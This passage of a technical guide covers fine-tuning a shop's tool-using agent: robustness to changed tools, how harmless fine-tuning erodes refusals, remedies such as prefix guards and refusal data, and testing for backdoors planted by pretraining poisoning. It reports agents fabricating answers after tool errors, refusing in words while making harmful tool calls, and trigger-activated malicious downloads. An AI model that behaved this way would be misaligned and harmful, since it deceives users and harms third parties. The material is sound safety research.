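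The shop could next test the agent in a held-out environment, such as the airline tasks in τ-bench, which involve a different business with its own rules. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Performance improved a lot in the training environment, improved less in most of the others, and sometimes fell. An agent that will only work in one shop doesn't need to get better at booking flights, but a large drop there, like the one on Maze, suggests that training has damaged more general abilities.

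Finally, the shop should rerun the tests whenever a tool changes. A new version number should trigger a rerun even if the description is the same, because of cases like those in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*. The tests should compare the final state of the order database with the correct one, as τ-bench does, because the agent's messages may not reveal a problem. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged plausible but wrong values from tools far less often than explicit errors. If the renamed-tool test fails after an update that changed only names, the shop may be able to avoid retraining by continuing to show the agent the old names and having a small program translate its calls into the new ones.

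## Training choices that limit overfitting

A team whose agent fails these tests can change how long it trains the model, the learning rate, which weights it adjusts, how varied the data is, and whether it uses supervised or reinforcement learning. The evidence from agents is much stronger for varied data than for any particular learning rate.

### Passes over the data and early stopping

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), who ran the experiments with forbidden and obsolete tools described earlier, measured how overfitting developed during training. They built a simulated map service with twelve tools for looking up places in Beijing, measuring distances and calculating ticket prices. Each question took one to six steps to answer. They replaced names and phone numbers with random ones so that the model couldn't answer from memory, and used different places for training and testing.

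They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 6,050 samples and tested it on 880. One copy received supervised fine-tuning of all its weights for 800 steps, and another received reinforcement learning for 280 steps. The researchers then changed the test in four tiers:

1. Perception: the wording of the request, or the names and descriptions of the tools.
2. Interaction: what a tool returns, such as an error, an empty result or an instruction to use another tool.
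3. Reasoning: the rule a tool follows, or the order in which the agent has to use the tools.
4. Internalisation: tasks that the agent can't solve, and a move from maps to medical registration that keeps the same underlying steps.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Where the researchers changed several tools one at a time, the figure is an average.

| Change to the test | Untrained | Supervised, 200 steps | Supervised, 400 steps | Supervised, 800 steps | Reinforcement, 280 steps |
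|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 65.6 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Request padded with irrelevant text | 14.0 | 84.7 | 67.7 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Tool forbidden by its description | 20.8 | 34.7 | 47.1 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Tool name replaced by a random label | 22.4 | 48.6 | 58.2 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 43.9 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Tool names its replacement | 23.1 | 43.4 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
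| Adult discount rule changed | 28.0 | 72.8 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Order of tools reversed | 20.2 | 16.9 | 13.4 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Medical registration | 26.8 | 39.4 | 54.6 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

In Lv and colleagues' experiments, supervised training opened a large gap between scores on the ordinary and changed tests within the first 200 to 400 steps. Most of the gaps then stayed about the same or shrank, which supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that robustness declines as training goes on. The changed discount rule fits that conclusion best, because the score on it fell from 72.8% to 68.9% while the ordinary score rose by 17 points.

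The paper's summary makes the early losses look bigger than they are. The losses given earlier for a forbidden tool (about 30%, 68% and 50%) are relative to each version's ordinary score. In percentage points, they are 9, 44 and 41. The version at 200 steps is also an odd baseline because it did much better on padded requests than on plain ones.

The usual rule for early stopping would have worked badly here. The ordinary score barely moved after step 400, so a developer watching only that score would have stopped there and missed the gains from the next 400 steps, which were 7 points with random labels and 26 with the order of tools reversed. Longer training doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the late recovery was uneven in Gu and colleagues' tests, so the shop still has to test several saved versions on changed tools.

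It is harder to say how many passes over the data the shop should plan for. Lv and colleagues report steps and a batch size of 2, but the batch size could be per GPU, so the number of passes is unclear. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Gym*, made a single pass over 11,600 to 19,900 trajectories. Each of their five models, which had 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, improved by 17 to 30 points on average across three tool-use benchmarks. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, made three passes over nine million examples. Neither team compared different numbers of passes, but the *Trajectory2Gym* results show that one pass can be enough for a large gain.

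### Learning rate, and full training or LoRA

A high learning rate moves the weights further at each step, so a model can in principle overfit even in one short pass. Lv and colleagues used a rate of 0.00003 for full supervised training. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 0.0002 for LoRA, which roughly fits Thinking Machines' rule that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full training. Neither team compared learning rates for their effect on the agent's robustness, so these values are only sensible starting points.

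The evidence is better for a related setting in reinforcement learning, the KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, the same tasks through different interfaces. In one, the agent has to ask which arguments a tool takes before calling it. After training on a mixture that included this interface, the model's success rate with it rose from 7% to 75% without the penalty, but only to 25% with a small one. The penalty made almost no difference with the original interface.

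The penalty seemed to help when the training data was narrower. The researchers trained the model only on an interface that splits each action into several calls, then tested it on another that requires the agent to look up a reference first. Its success rate on the second interface fell from 77% to 63% without the penalty and rose to 81% with it. Each figure comes from only one or two runs. Still, it makes sense that a model trained on narrow data needs to stay closer to where it started than one trained on varied data. A lower learning rate might have a similar effect, but these experiments don't test that.

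LoRA didn't prevent overfitting to the interface, even though it adjusts far fewer weights than full training and so might leave less room for memorising. When Liu and colleagues used LoRA to train the model on the original interface alone, it gained 2 points there and lost 26 when they merged the tools into larger ones. Lv and colleagues' fully trained model also overfitted. Neither team compared the two methods on the same data, so their work doesn't show which overfits more.

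The shop should probably start with LoRA because it is cheaper, so the shop can afford several runs, and because removing the add-on restores the base model exactly. Several runs are useful because the random seed alone can change the result substantially. Four of Liu and colleagues' supervised LoRA runs on mixed interfaces differed only in their seeds, but scored between 42% and 84% with the original interface. The untrained model scored 77%. A developer who trained only once could easily have ended up with a much worse agent than the untrained model and mistakenly blamed the data.

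### Varied interfaces, wording and failures

Liu and colleagues' main experiment tests whether varied interfaces make an agent more robust. They wrote 168 simulated operations in twelve areas, such as heating, calendars and car navigation, and 2,748 test requests. A program rewrote the interface in nine basic ways, including merging, splitting and renaming tools or spreading one action over several calls. It translated every call back into the original operation, so the tasks and their correct outcomes stayed the same.

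The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests from eight of the areas. Some runs used only the original interface, while others rotated among seven. The first column of figures below gives the untrained model's success rate, and the others give the change after training in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Interface | Untrained | Supervised, original only | Supervised, varied | Reinforcement, original only | Reinforcement, varied |
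|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| All tools in an area merged into one | 36% | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| One merged tool per area, all areas shown | 66% | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Several calls for each action | 28% | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Arguments looked up first | 7% | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |
| Reference looked up first | 77% | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |

Varied data produced most of the large gains with both training methods. Supervised learning made the model worse at using some interfaces it had already handled well, including the original one, while reinforcement learning did not.

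Part of the gain carried over to the four areas the researchers had kept out of training. With the interface that needs several calls per action, supervised learning kept 43% of its gain and reinforcement learning kept 65%. With the interface where the agent looks up arguments first, they kept 67% and 71%, respectively. The 43% average is unreliable because individual runs kept between 8% and 61%.

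The gains did not extend to every new interface. In a separate supervised experiment, the model improved by 14.6 points on the kinds of interface change it had trained on, 11.2 on a stronger version of one of them and 8.8 on new combinations. It lost 2.4 points on new kinds of change, such as grouping related tools together. On four existing benchmarks with rewritten tools, reinforcement learning on the varied mixture added about 3 points for interfaces in the mixture and 0.3 for the others.

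Training an agent on one interface can improve its performance on others, but a developer can't count on it. When Liu and colleagues used supervised training only on the interface with several calls per action, success rose from 37% to 75% with fully merged tools and from 7% to 35% with arguments looked up first. They conclude that training fixes an agent's failures with an interface only if the training data contains that interface, which is a little too strong given these results. If the shop knows it will soon merge its refund and order tools, it should put the merged version in the training data.

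The wording of the requests mattered at least as much as their number. Liu and colleagues compared stiff, templated requests with casual versions of the same requests. The model averaged 68% in the held-out areas after training on 500 casual examples, but only 61% after training on 4,000 templated ones. Going beyond 1,000 casual examples didn't help. The test requests were casual too, so the result favors training on messages that sound like real customers. The shop's staff conversations already contain such messages, but customer messages invented by a teacher model may not sound real.

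Training data also needs examples of things going wrong. Hu and colleagues examined 34,772 candidate trajectories and found that 41% contained at most two actions worth training on, and only 10% contained a sound action after a real error. They therefore created more tasks with the rarer patterns, such as a failed lookup followed by a question to the customer and a second attempt. They kept the failed call in the trajectory as context but computed the loss only on the recovery. They also left out actions that the agent couldn't have justified from what it had seen, such as using an order number available only to the recording software.

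Their large gains came from this whole procedure, so they don't show how much the added variety contributed. One of the airline test sets also contained tasks used in training.

Lv and colleagues tested a more specific remedy, which they call Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning. A program alters 30% of the training trajectories, and the rest stay as they were. It makes three kinds of alteration:

- It inserts an unexpected tool result, such as a notice that the tool is obsolete, followed by the correct response.
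- It inserts a fatal error with no alternative tool, followed by an admission that the agent can't complete the task.
- It renames tools and rewords their descriptions.

The table shows the effect after 800 steps of supervised training. The first three numeric columns give the change in accuracy relative to the ordinary test, and the last gives the share of impossible tasks on which the agent admitted failure.

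| Altered training data | Forbidden tool | Tool names its replacement | Order reversed | Admits failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected results only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| New names and descriptions only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Each alteration mostly fixed the problem it resembled, which fits what Liu and colleagues found. The encouraging exception was that new names and descriptions also helped a lot when the tools were in reverse order, although no alteration had reversed them. Perhaps the model had learned to read the descriptions more carefully.

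The exact gains are less certain than the table suggests. For the replaced tool and the reversed order, the losses without altered data don't match the paper's detailed results. The paper reports that the altered data turned the losses into gains of 23 to 29 at 200 steps, but those gains are measured against the oddly low ordinary score at that point. The improvement after 800 steps is probably too large for these problems to explain.

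The drawbacks are mostly unmeasured. Raising the altered share from 30% to 40% made all four results slightly worse, so too much alteration seems to leave too little ordinary practice. The paper doesn't report how the treated model did on the ordinary test, or how often it gave up on tasks it could have completed. It can't have given up on everything, since it still did well on the three solvable tests. But a shop agent that admits failure on 99.6% of impossible refunds would be a poor choice if it also turned away one in ten customers whose refunds were possible, so the shop has to measure how often that happens itself.

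### Several environments and general data

Training an agent in one environment does little to improve its performance in others, even with reinforcement learning. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* reports results for 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models trained separately in each of five environments: WebShop, TextCraft, ALFWorld, BabyAI and SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 points in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3.

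Learning carried over well from easy to hard tasks within one environment. After the 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. This is encouraging for the shop, because its agent will always work with the same few tools.

The effect on other environments depended on what the model had learned in the training environment. Practice at searching in SearchQA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, while training on BabyAI lowered it to 10.3. The researchers attribute the drop to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step, which led the agent to rely on a list that WebShop doesn't provide. That is plausible, but it can't fully explain the results, because the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same BabyAI training.

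Adding environments helped most when the agent would later use them. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, and its WebShop score stayed almost unchanged at 86.3. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. But sequential training didn't protect abilities that the training environments didn't exercise. When a model trained on TextCraft was then trained on BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0.

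Developers often mix general examples into agent data to protect such abilities. In Chang and colleagues' supervised mixture, chat, science, mathematics and programming supplied about two thirds of the tokens that counted towards the loss, and agent tasks supplied the rest. Developers who mix data should measure the proportions in tokens rather than examples, because general agent tasks made up 40% of the examples in this mixture but only 14% of those tokens.

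The team didn't train a comparison model without the general data, so this recipe doesn't show that mixing prevents overfitting. They also started from a model with no chat training, which had to learn all these skills anyway. The shop starts from a finished chat model and only needs to avoid damaging it. The shop can begin without general data and add some if its tests show that the model has lost skills.

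### Supervised or reinforcement learning

Many people believe that supervised learning leads models to memorise, while reinforcement learning leads them to generalise. Chu and colleagues put this view in the title of a 2025 paper, but Lv and colleagues point out that the paper did not cover tool use.

Newer results on agents partly support this view. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with reinforcement learning adapted far better when a tool's output named its replacement (89% against 57%) and when the task moved to medical registration (88% against 59%). It also relied less on familiar tool names. Retraining with a real mapping service in place of the simulated distance tool produced the same broad pattern. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, only supervised learning made the model worse at using interfaces it could already handle. However, reinforcement learning had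 the same effect in their narrower test, which used a single interface and no KL penalty.

The likely reason is that an agent in reinforcement learning usually fails the task and gets less reward if it ignores an error from one of its own calls. A model that copies clean recordings is never trained on errors, so it can learn to carry on as if every call had worked. Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they trained on the interface with several calls per action and tested on the one where the agent looks up arguments first. Success reached 49% if the training environment rejected invalid calls, but only about 8% if it silently corrected them.

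Reinforcement learning had weaknesses too. When Lv and colleagues padded requests with irrelevant chatter, the score of the model trained this way fell from 91% to 61%, while the supervised model's fell from 82% to 75%. Customers with a lost parcel often write long, rambling messages, so this weakness could matter more to the shop than a renamed tool. Both models did badly when the researchers reversed the order of the tools.

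The two models also failed differently on impossible tasks. The supervised model tended to ignore a fatal error and invent an answer. The other model usually detected the error but often invented an answer anyway. In one case it reported that the distance tool was unavailable, then assumed 10,000 metres. Every training task had a correct answer, so nothing in training taught the model that it could stop without giving one.

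The comparison between supervised and reinforcement learning is also less clear-cut than the slogan implies. Liu and colleagues trained both models on templated requests, which their own wording experiment shows badly hurt supervised learning. Lv and colleagues removed most of the supervised model's losses by altering the trajectories, without any reinforcement learning. The study of five environments included no supervised models for comparison, and its small gains elsewhere are weak evidence of broad generalisation. Much of the apparent memorising seems to come from clean, repetitive data, which a developer can change while still using supervised learning, the simpler method.

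No single training method was best on every test. When Liu and colleagues trained an airline agent, supervised learning alone scored 40 points higher than reinforcement learning alone on generated tasks, but 10 points lower on the airline tasks of τ-bench's successor. On those benchmark tasks, supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning scored 11 points higher than supervised learning alone. Using both in that order is reasonable, provided developers check after each stage that it helped.

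### A default recipe for the shop

The settings below are for fine-tuning a base model that can already chat and call tools on the 4,000 screened conversations. The learning rate comes from Liu and colleagues, and the share of altered data comes from Lv and colleagues. Nobody has tested the whole combination, so the signs that a setting needs changing matter more than its starting value.

| Setting | Start with | Change it if |
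|---|---|---|
| Length of training | One pass, saving several versions | Scores on changed tools are still rising at the end (add a pass), or they fall while the ordinary score rises (use an earlier version) |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 with LoRA | Other abilities fall below the base model's (halve it), or the ordinary score barely moves (raise it) |
| Weights | LoRA, with three random seeds | All three runs stall well below the target, even at a higher learning rate (try full training) |
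| Variety | 2,800 ordinary conversations and 1,200 altered ones | The agent fails on one kind of change (add that kind), or gives up on tasks it could complete (use fewer impossible ones) |
| General data | None | The agent gets worse at other tasks it needs to handle (add examples of those, counted in tokens) |
| Method | Supervised learning | The agent still ignores errors or repeats failed calls after training on varied data (add reinforcement learning) |

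The altered conversations should include new tool names, changed refund rules, failed lookups and refunds that the agent can't complete. The shop should keep some kinds of change out of training and use them for testing, because an agent that handles the changes it trained on may still fail on others. The shop should also change one setting at a time and compare averages over the three seeds, because chance can make two runs differ by more than the setting does.

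If the shop adds reinforcement learning, its simulated environment should reject invalid calls and include some impossible tasks where the agent earns the reward only by admitting failure. Lv and colleagues didn't test such a reward, but it directly addresses the failure they found. The simulated customers should also go off topic a little.

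## Checking that the agent still refuses harmful tasks

Suppose the shop follows this recipe, and its agent now copes with renamed tools and admits when a refund is impossible. A customer then gives an order number and asks for the delivery address, explaining that an ex-partner has moved away and won't say where. The base model might well have refused. The fine-tuned agent may look up the order and give out the address, even though nobody put anything malicious in its training data.

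### How harmless data weakens refusals

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them. But in the shop's 4,000 conversations, every request is legitimate and the agent always starts the task. Supervised fine-tuning on these conversations makes the model more likely to respond the same way. The model could learn to start only legitimate tasks, but learning to start every task lowers the loss just as much.

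The usual filter makes the data even more one-sided. If the teacher refuses a request during recording, the task ends unfinished and the filter discards the conversation. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a similar side effect. A filter removed training examples that had taught a small model to deny having tools it had just received, but it also removed examples in which declining to use a tool was right. Out of 240 irrelevant requests, the resulting model called a tool on 33 more than its base model did.

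One way to understand the problem is as overfitting to one-sided data. The training examples show only compliance, so the model learns a rule ("always start the task") that fits all of them but not every task the agent is given in use. Unlike bias amplification, this doesn't require any difference between groups. This framing isn't standard, and the main study of the effect in agents calls it unintended misalignment.

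Researchers first saw the problem in chat models. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data reduced refusals and that ten deliberately harmful examples were enough to break a model's safeguards, according to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026).

### Before and after fine-tuning

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, a separate study from *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this on agents. They fine-tuned three open models on harmless recordings of web browsing and, separately, of tasks solved by writing code. They also fine-tuned two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the code data.

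The web agents' ordinary test was 165 tasks from WebArena. Their harmful test, WebDojo, had 63 tasks, such as buying drugs, posting abuse or uploading illegal files, on seven mock websites. A program checked the resulting page to see whether the agent had completed the task, and checked the reply for typical refusal phrases. The code agents' ordinary test was 124 simulated household tasks, and their harmful test was 2,085 requests for risky code, such as a script that deletes system files.

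| Model and test | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
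| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Completed harm rose in every row, and refusals fell in six of the eight. The exceptions are GLM and Qwen on the web test, where refusals rose slightly. Both models had refused only two of the 63 tasks before training, so their refusals could not have fallen by much.

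### Lost refusals or added competence

An agent can complete more harmful tasks because it refuses fewer of them or because it has become better at using websites. Converting the web percentages back into numbers of tasks helps to separate these two causes. The "attempted but failed" column below is 63 minus the other two columns.

| Model | | Refused | Attempted but failed | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
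| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 20 | 28 | 15 |
| | After | 5 | 19 | 39 |
| GLM-4-9B | Before | 2 | 44 | 17 |
| | After | 3 | 26 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | 2 | 52 | 9 |
| | After | 8 | 19 | 36 |

For GLM and Qwen, the whole increase seems to come from competence. They were already willing to do nearly everything on the list and mostly failed at it. Llama is a mixed case. Write $N$ for the number of harmful tasks, $r$ for the share the agent refuses and $c$ for the share of attempted tasks it completes. The number completed is then

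$$H = N(1-r)\,c$$

Fine-tuning raised Llama's $c$ from 35% (15 of 43) to 67% (39 of 58). The model would have completed about 29 harmful tasks if only $c$ had changed, and about 20 if only the refusals had changed, so competence probably contributed more to the rise from 15 to 39 than lost refusals did.

This calculation assumes that the tasks Llama used to refuse are about as easy as the rest. It also counts stalling or giving a vague warning as a failed attempt, so some of the "added competence" could be the model becoming less reluctant. The published totals can't settle this, but a task-by-task comparison could, by showing how many of the 20 initially refused tasks Llama later completed.

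The calculation also shows that keeping the refusal rate steady isn't enough. At its new level of competence, Llama would have to refuse about 41 of the 63 tasks (65%) to do no more harm than it did before training, when it refused 32%.

On the code test, Llama completed many more harmful tasks with no measured gain on ordinary ones, which suggests that lost refusals mattered more there. But household tasks are a poor measure of skill at writing system scripts. The paper's figures for this model are also inconsistent, which leaves the exact size of the change uncertain, though its direction is clear. In another table, the fine-tuned agent scores 84.3% on the ordinary code tasks instead of 71.8%, and completes 76.2% of the harmful tasks on the web test instead of 61.9%.

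The tests also affect the refusal rates. The web agents' prompt included the instruction "try your best not to reject user's demand", which probably lowered refusals both before and after training. Some of the code requests labeled harmful look routine, such as copying a list of software sources to another folder, so refusing isn't always clearly right.

### How general the loss is

Other studies disagree about how much harmless data weakens refusals. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues trained the same Llama model on harmless question-and-answer data and attacked it with prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The attacks' success rate started at 18.8% and rose by 1 to 3 percentage points, compared with 24 to 43 points after training on harmful data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 100 harmless examples were enough to make chat models comply with more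 than half of the harmful requests. Pandey and colleagues used LoRA and stopped training early, while the second study updated all the weights, which may explain part of the difference.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, on harmless tool-use recordings barely changed its refusal rate on AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 harmful agent tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. The rate went from 28.4% to 27.8%. The model's score for carrying out the harmful tasks fell from 57.5% to 45.6%, probably because it had become worse at this kind of task rather than more cautious, since its score on the harmless counterparts also fell, from 83.6% to 63.2%.

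Reinforcement learning can also make an agent less safe. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that a model gave harmful answers up to twice as often when it had a search tool. After training that rewarded only correct answers, the rate was up to three times that of the model without search.

Knowing that the data is harmless therefore doesn't let a developer predict how much fine-tuning will weaken the agent's refusals. The effect seems to depend on the model, the data and how far training moves the weights.

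### Guiding the opening words

Hahm and colleagues noticed that refusals nearly always begin the same way. On the web test, every refusal by the original Llama model started with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, the model was much more likely to start with words that begin a task. So they tried writing the agent's first words themselves. When they started every response with "I can't", the fine-tuned agent refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

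Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), uses a less one-sided opening. GPT-4o proposes sentences, a program scores each on a few harmful and harmless tasks, and GPT-4o receives the best ones as examples for the next round. The best sentence for the Llama web agent was an instruction to help with constructive tasks and refuse harmful ones. With this opening, the agent refused 79% of the harmful web tasks and completed 9.5%. Across the models, PING raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on the web test and 45 on the code test, while success on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 1.8 points.

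The gains were uneven. On the code test, Llama still refused only 36% of the harmful requests and Qwen 30%, slightly less than the 33% Qwen refused with a separate guardrail model. Gemini doesn't let developers write the start of a response, so the researchers put the sentence at the end of the user's message. Its refusal rate rose to 69.5%, and its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 83.9% to 79.0%. The same placement had little effect on the Llama web agent, which refused only 14% of harmful tasks.

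The shop may also see a larger drop in performance on ordinary tasks than the small average. Most ordinary benchmark tasks look nothing like harmful ones, but a customer who wants a refund sent to a new card can look a lot like a thief.

### Adding refusals to the training data

The more direct remedy is to put the missing examples back into the training data. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a set of 18,749 examples that mixes refusals of harmful agent tasks with completions of harmless ones. They used it to train three models of about 8 billion parameters each, then tested them on AgentHarm.

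| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks wrongly refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% → 79.5% | 0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

Without the harmless examples in the training mixture, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell to about 35%, and it wrongly refused more of them. Prompting the fully trained Qwen to refuse harmful requests raised correct refusals to 97%, but also raised incorrect refusals to 29%.

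Harder tests reveal a much larger loss of ability, even though these results look excellent. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data. The model then handled 100% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks safely, up from 60.8%, but its success rate on a test of long tool-use tasks fell from 64% to 17%. They conclude that the model had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls.

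That may be only part of the explanation, because fine-tuning on harmless tool data alone can do similar damage. In the *AgentDoG 1.5* experiment, it cut success on AgentDyn, a demanding set of tool-use tasks, from 49.4% to 25.0%. Adding 28,705 safety examples, which a model had checked for quality, raised AgentHarm refusals to 75.0% but cut AgentDyn success further, to 6.1%. However, the same final model scored higher than the original on a simpler test of tool calls (81% against 76%).

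Reinforcement learning has given a better trade-off between safety and accuracy, at least for search agents. Zhan and colleagues trained an agent on a mix of ordinary and harmful questions. For the harmful questions, they rewarded answers that were both safe and useful, such as an explanation of the law. They also rewarded safe search queries. This cut harmful answers by about 90% and kept accuracy close to that of an agent trained only to answer correctly.

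Nobody seems to have compared PING with adding refusals to the training data on the same agent. PING had the smaller measured downside and needs no retraining, so it is sensible to try it first on a finished agent. If the shop hasn't trained yet, it should include some refusals, each paired with a similar request that the agent should fulfil. It can't rely on adding a standard safety set, because *DataRx* (2026) found that mixing in random safety examples gave highly inconsistent results. The recipe's examples of impossible refunds probably won't be enough either, since in Lv and colleagues' experiments each kind of altered data helped mainly with the problem it resembled.

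Later training doesn't necessarily undo earlier safety training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used preference training to make four models safer and then trained them again to be helpful. About 84% of the safety gain remained. But most of the test requests were legitimate ones that required care, such as deleting files to free up space, so the result doesn't directly contradict Hahm and colleagues.

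Refusal training can't reliably stop harmful requests when the harm isn't visible in the text. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that an agent's action is harmful when it exceeds the authority the user granted, and that software outside the model should enforce the limits. The shop's lookup tool could block lookups of any order that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer. Then the ex-partner's address would stay private even if the agent tried to reveal it.

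### The before-and-after check

The shop should write harmful tasks that use its own three tools and pair each with a similar harmless one. For example, it could pair a request for an ex-partner's address with a request for the customer's own address, and a spiteful fraud report against a neighbour with a report of a real stolen card. In a set as small as WebDojo's, one task changes the score by 1.6 points, so a couple of hundred held-out pairs would be better.

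The shop then runs the base model and the fine-tuned agent on the same tasks, with the same prompt and settings, in its simulated environment. It should report these figures separately for each:

- harmful tasks refused
- harmful tasks completed
- harmless tasks wrongly refused
- harmless tasks completed

A single safety score could obscure that Llama's refusals and competence both changed, and an agent that refuses everyone could score well. The shop's test plan should set a limit on completed harmful tasks as well as a target for refusals, because a more capable agent has to refuse more often to stay within that limit.

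The tools have to be switched on during the test. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that a model's refusals in chat did not reliably predict what it did with tools. In the worst case, 66% of the requests refused in chat still led to unsafe behaviour with tools. Some models refused in words but made the harmful tool call anyway, so the shop should use the tool log and the database to count the harmful actions that were completed.

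Whether an agent refuses a harmful task can also depend on when in a session the request comes. Sun and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B acted safely on 5.7% of harmful tasks when they came first in a session, but on 57.8% when they came after 20 ordinary tasks. All seven models they tested showed this pattern to some degree. After training on the AgentAlign data, however, Qwen3-4B was safest at the start. The shop should therefore test each harmful request both at the start of a session and after several ordinary requests.

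Some test customers should also keep pressing the agent after it refuses. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tool-use conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 eventually completed the harmful task in 47% of the cases where it had first refused, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The shop should repeat the check after each stage of training and whenever it changes the prompt. A good result doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the test may not contain the trigger that activates it.

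## Testing for and removing hidden malicious behaviour

Suppose the shop runs its finished agent on 300 simulated conversations, checks every tool call and finds nothing wrong. If the agent misbehaved at random in a share $p$ of conversations, it would get through $n$ of them cleanly with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

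For 300 runs, this is about 1%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below that, as long as real conversations resemble those in the test.

A backdoor breaks that condition because the attacker chooses when the trigger appears. If the trigger is a phrase that no ordinary customer would write, the agent behaves well during the test and afterwards, until the attacker poses as a customer and types the phrase. The 1% bound was correct for ordinary customers but doesn't cover the attacker, and testing another 3,000 conversations of the same kind wouldn't change that.

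More varied test conversations might expose a backdoor. In the backdoor removal study mentioned earlier, Huang and colleagues used triggers such as the language of the request, a formal writing style, the user's city and a range of network addresses. If French is the trigger, 300 conversations in English will never expose it, but ten in each of 30 languages almost certainly will, because the agents misbehaved nearly every time the trigger was present. This doesn't work when the trigger is a rare phrase or one city among thousands. Nobody seems to have measured how many backdoors a varied test would catch, but such a test costs the shop little more than a repetitive one.

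The shop also can't count on a backdoor activating without its trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compromised agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts at tasks without the trigger. Even at that rate, 300 runs would have only about a one in six chance of exposing the backdoor.

### Clean fine-tuning data and a poisoned base model

Even if the shop wrote all 4,000 conversations itself, it would still depend on whoever trained the base model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether an attacker who can only post text on the public web could plant a backdoor in a finished agent. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of about 100 billion tokens of web text, then used the text to train models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. They turned each model into a command-line agent, using only clean data for supervised fine-tuning,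 preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

The main result is an attack success rate of about 92% for the largest model, but the researchers counted successes generously. They gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and let it try each one 32 times. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt contained the malicious command.

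| Model size | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Average single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

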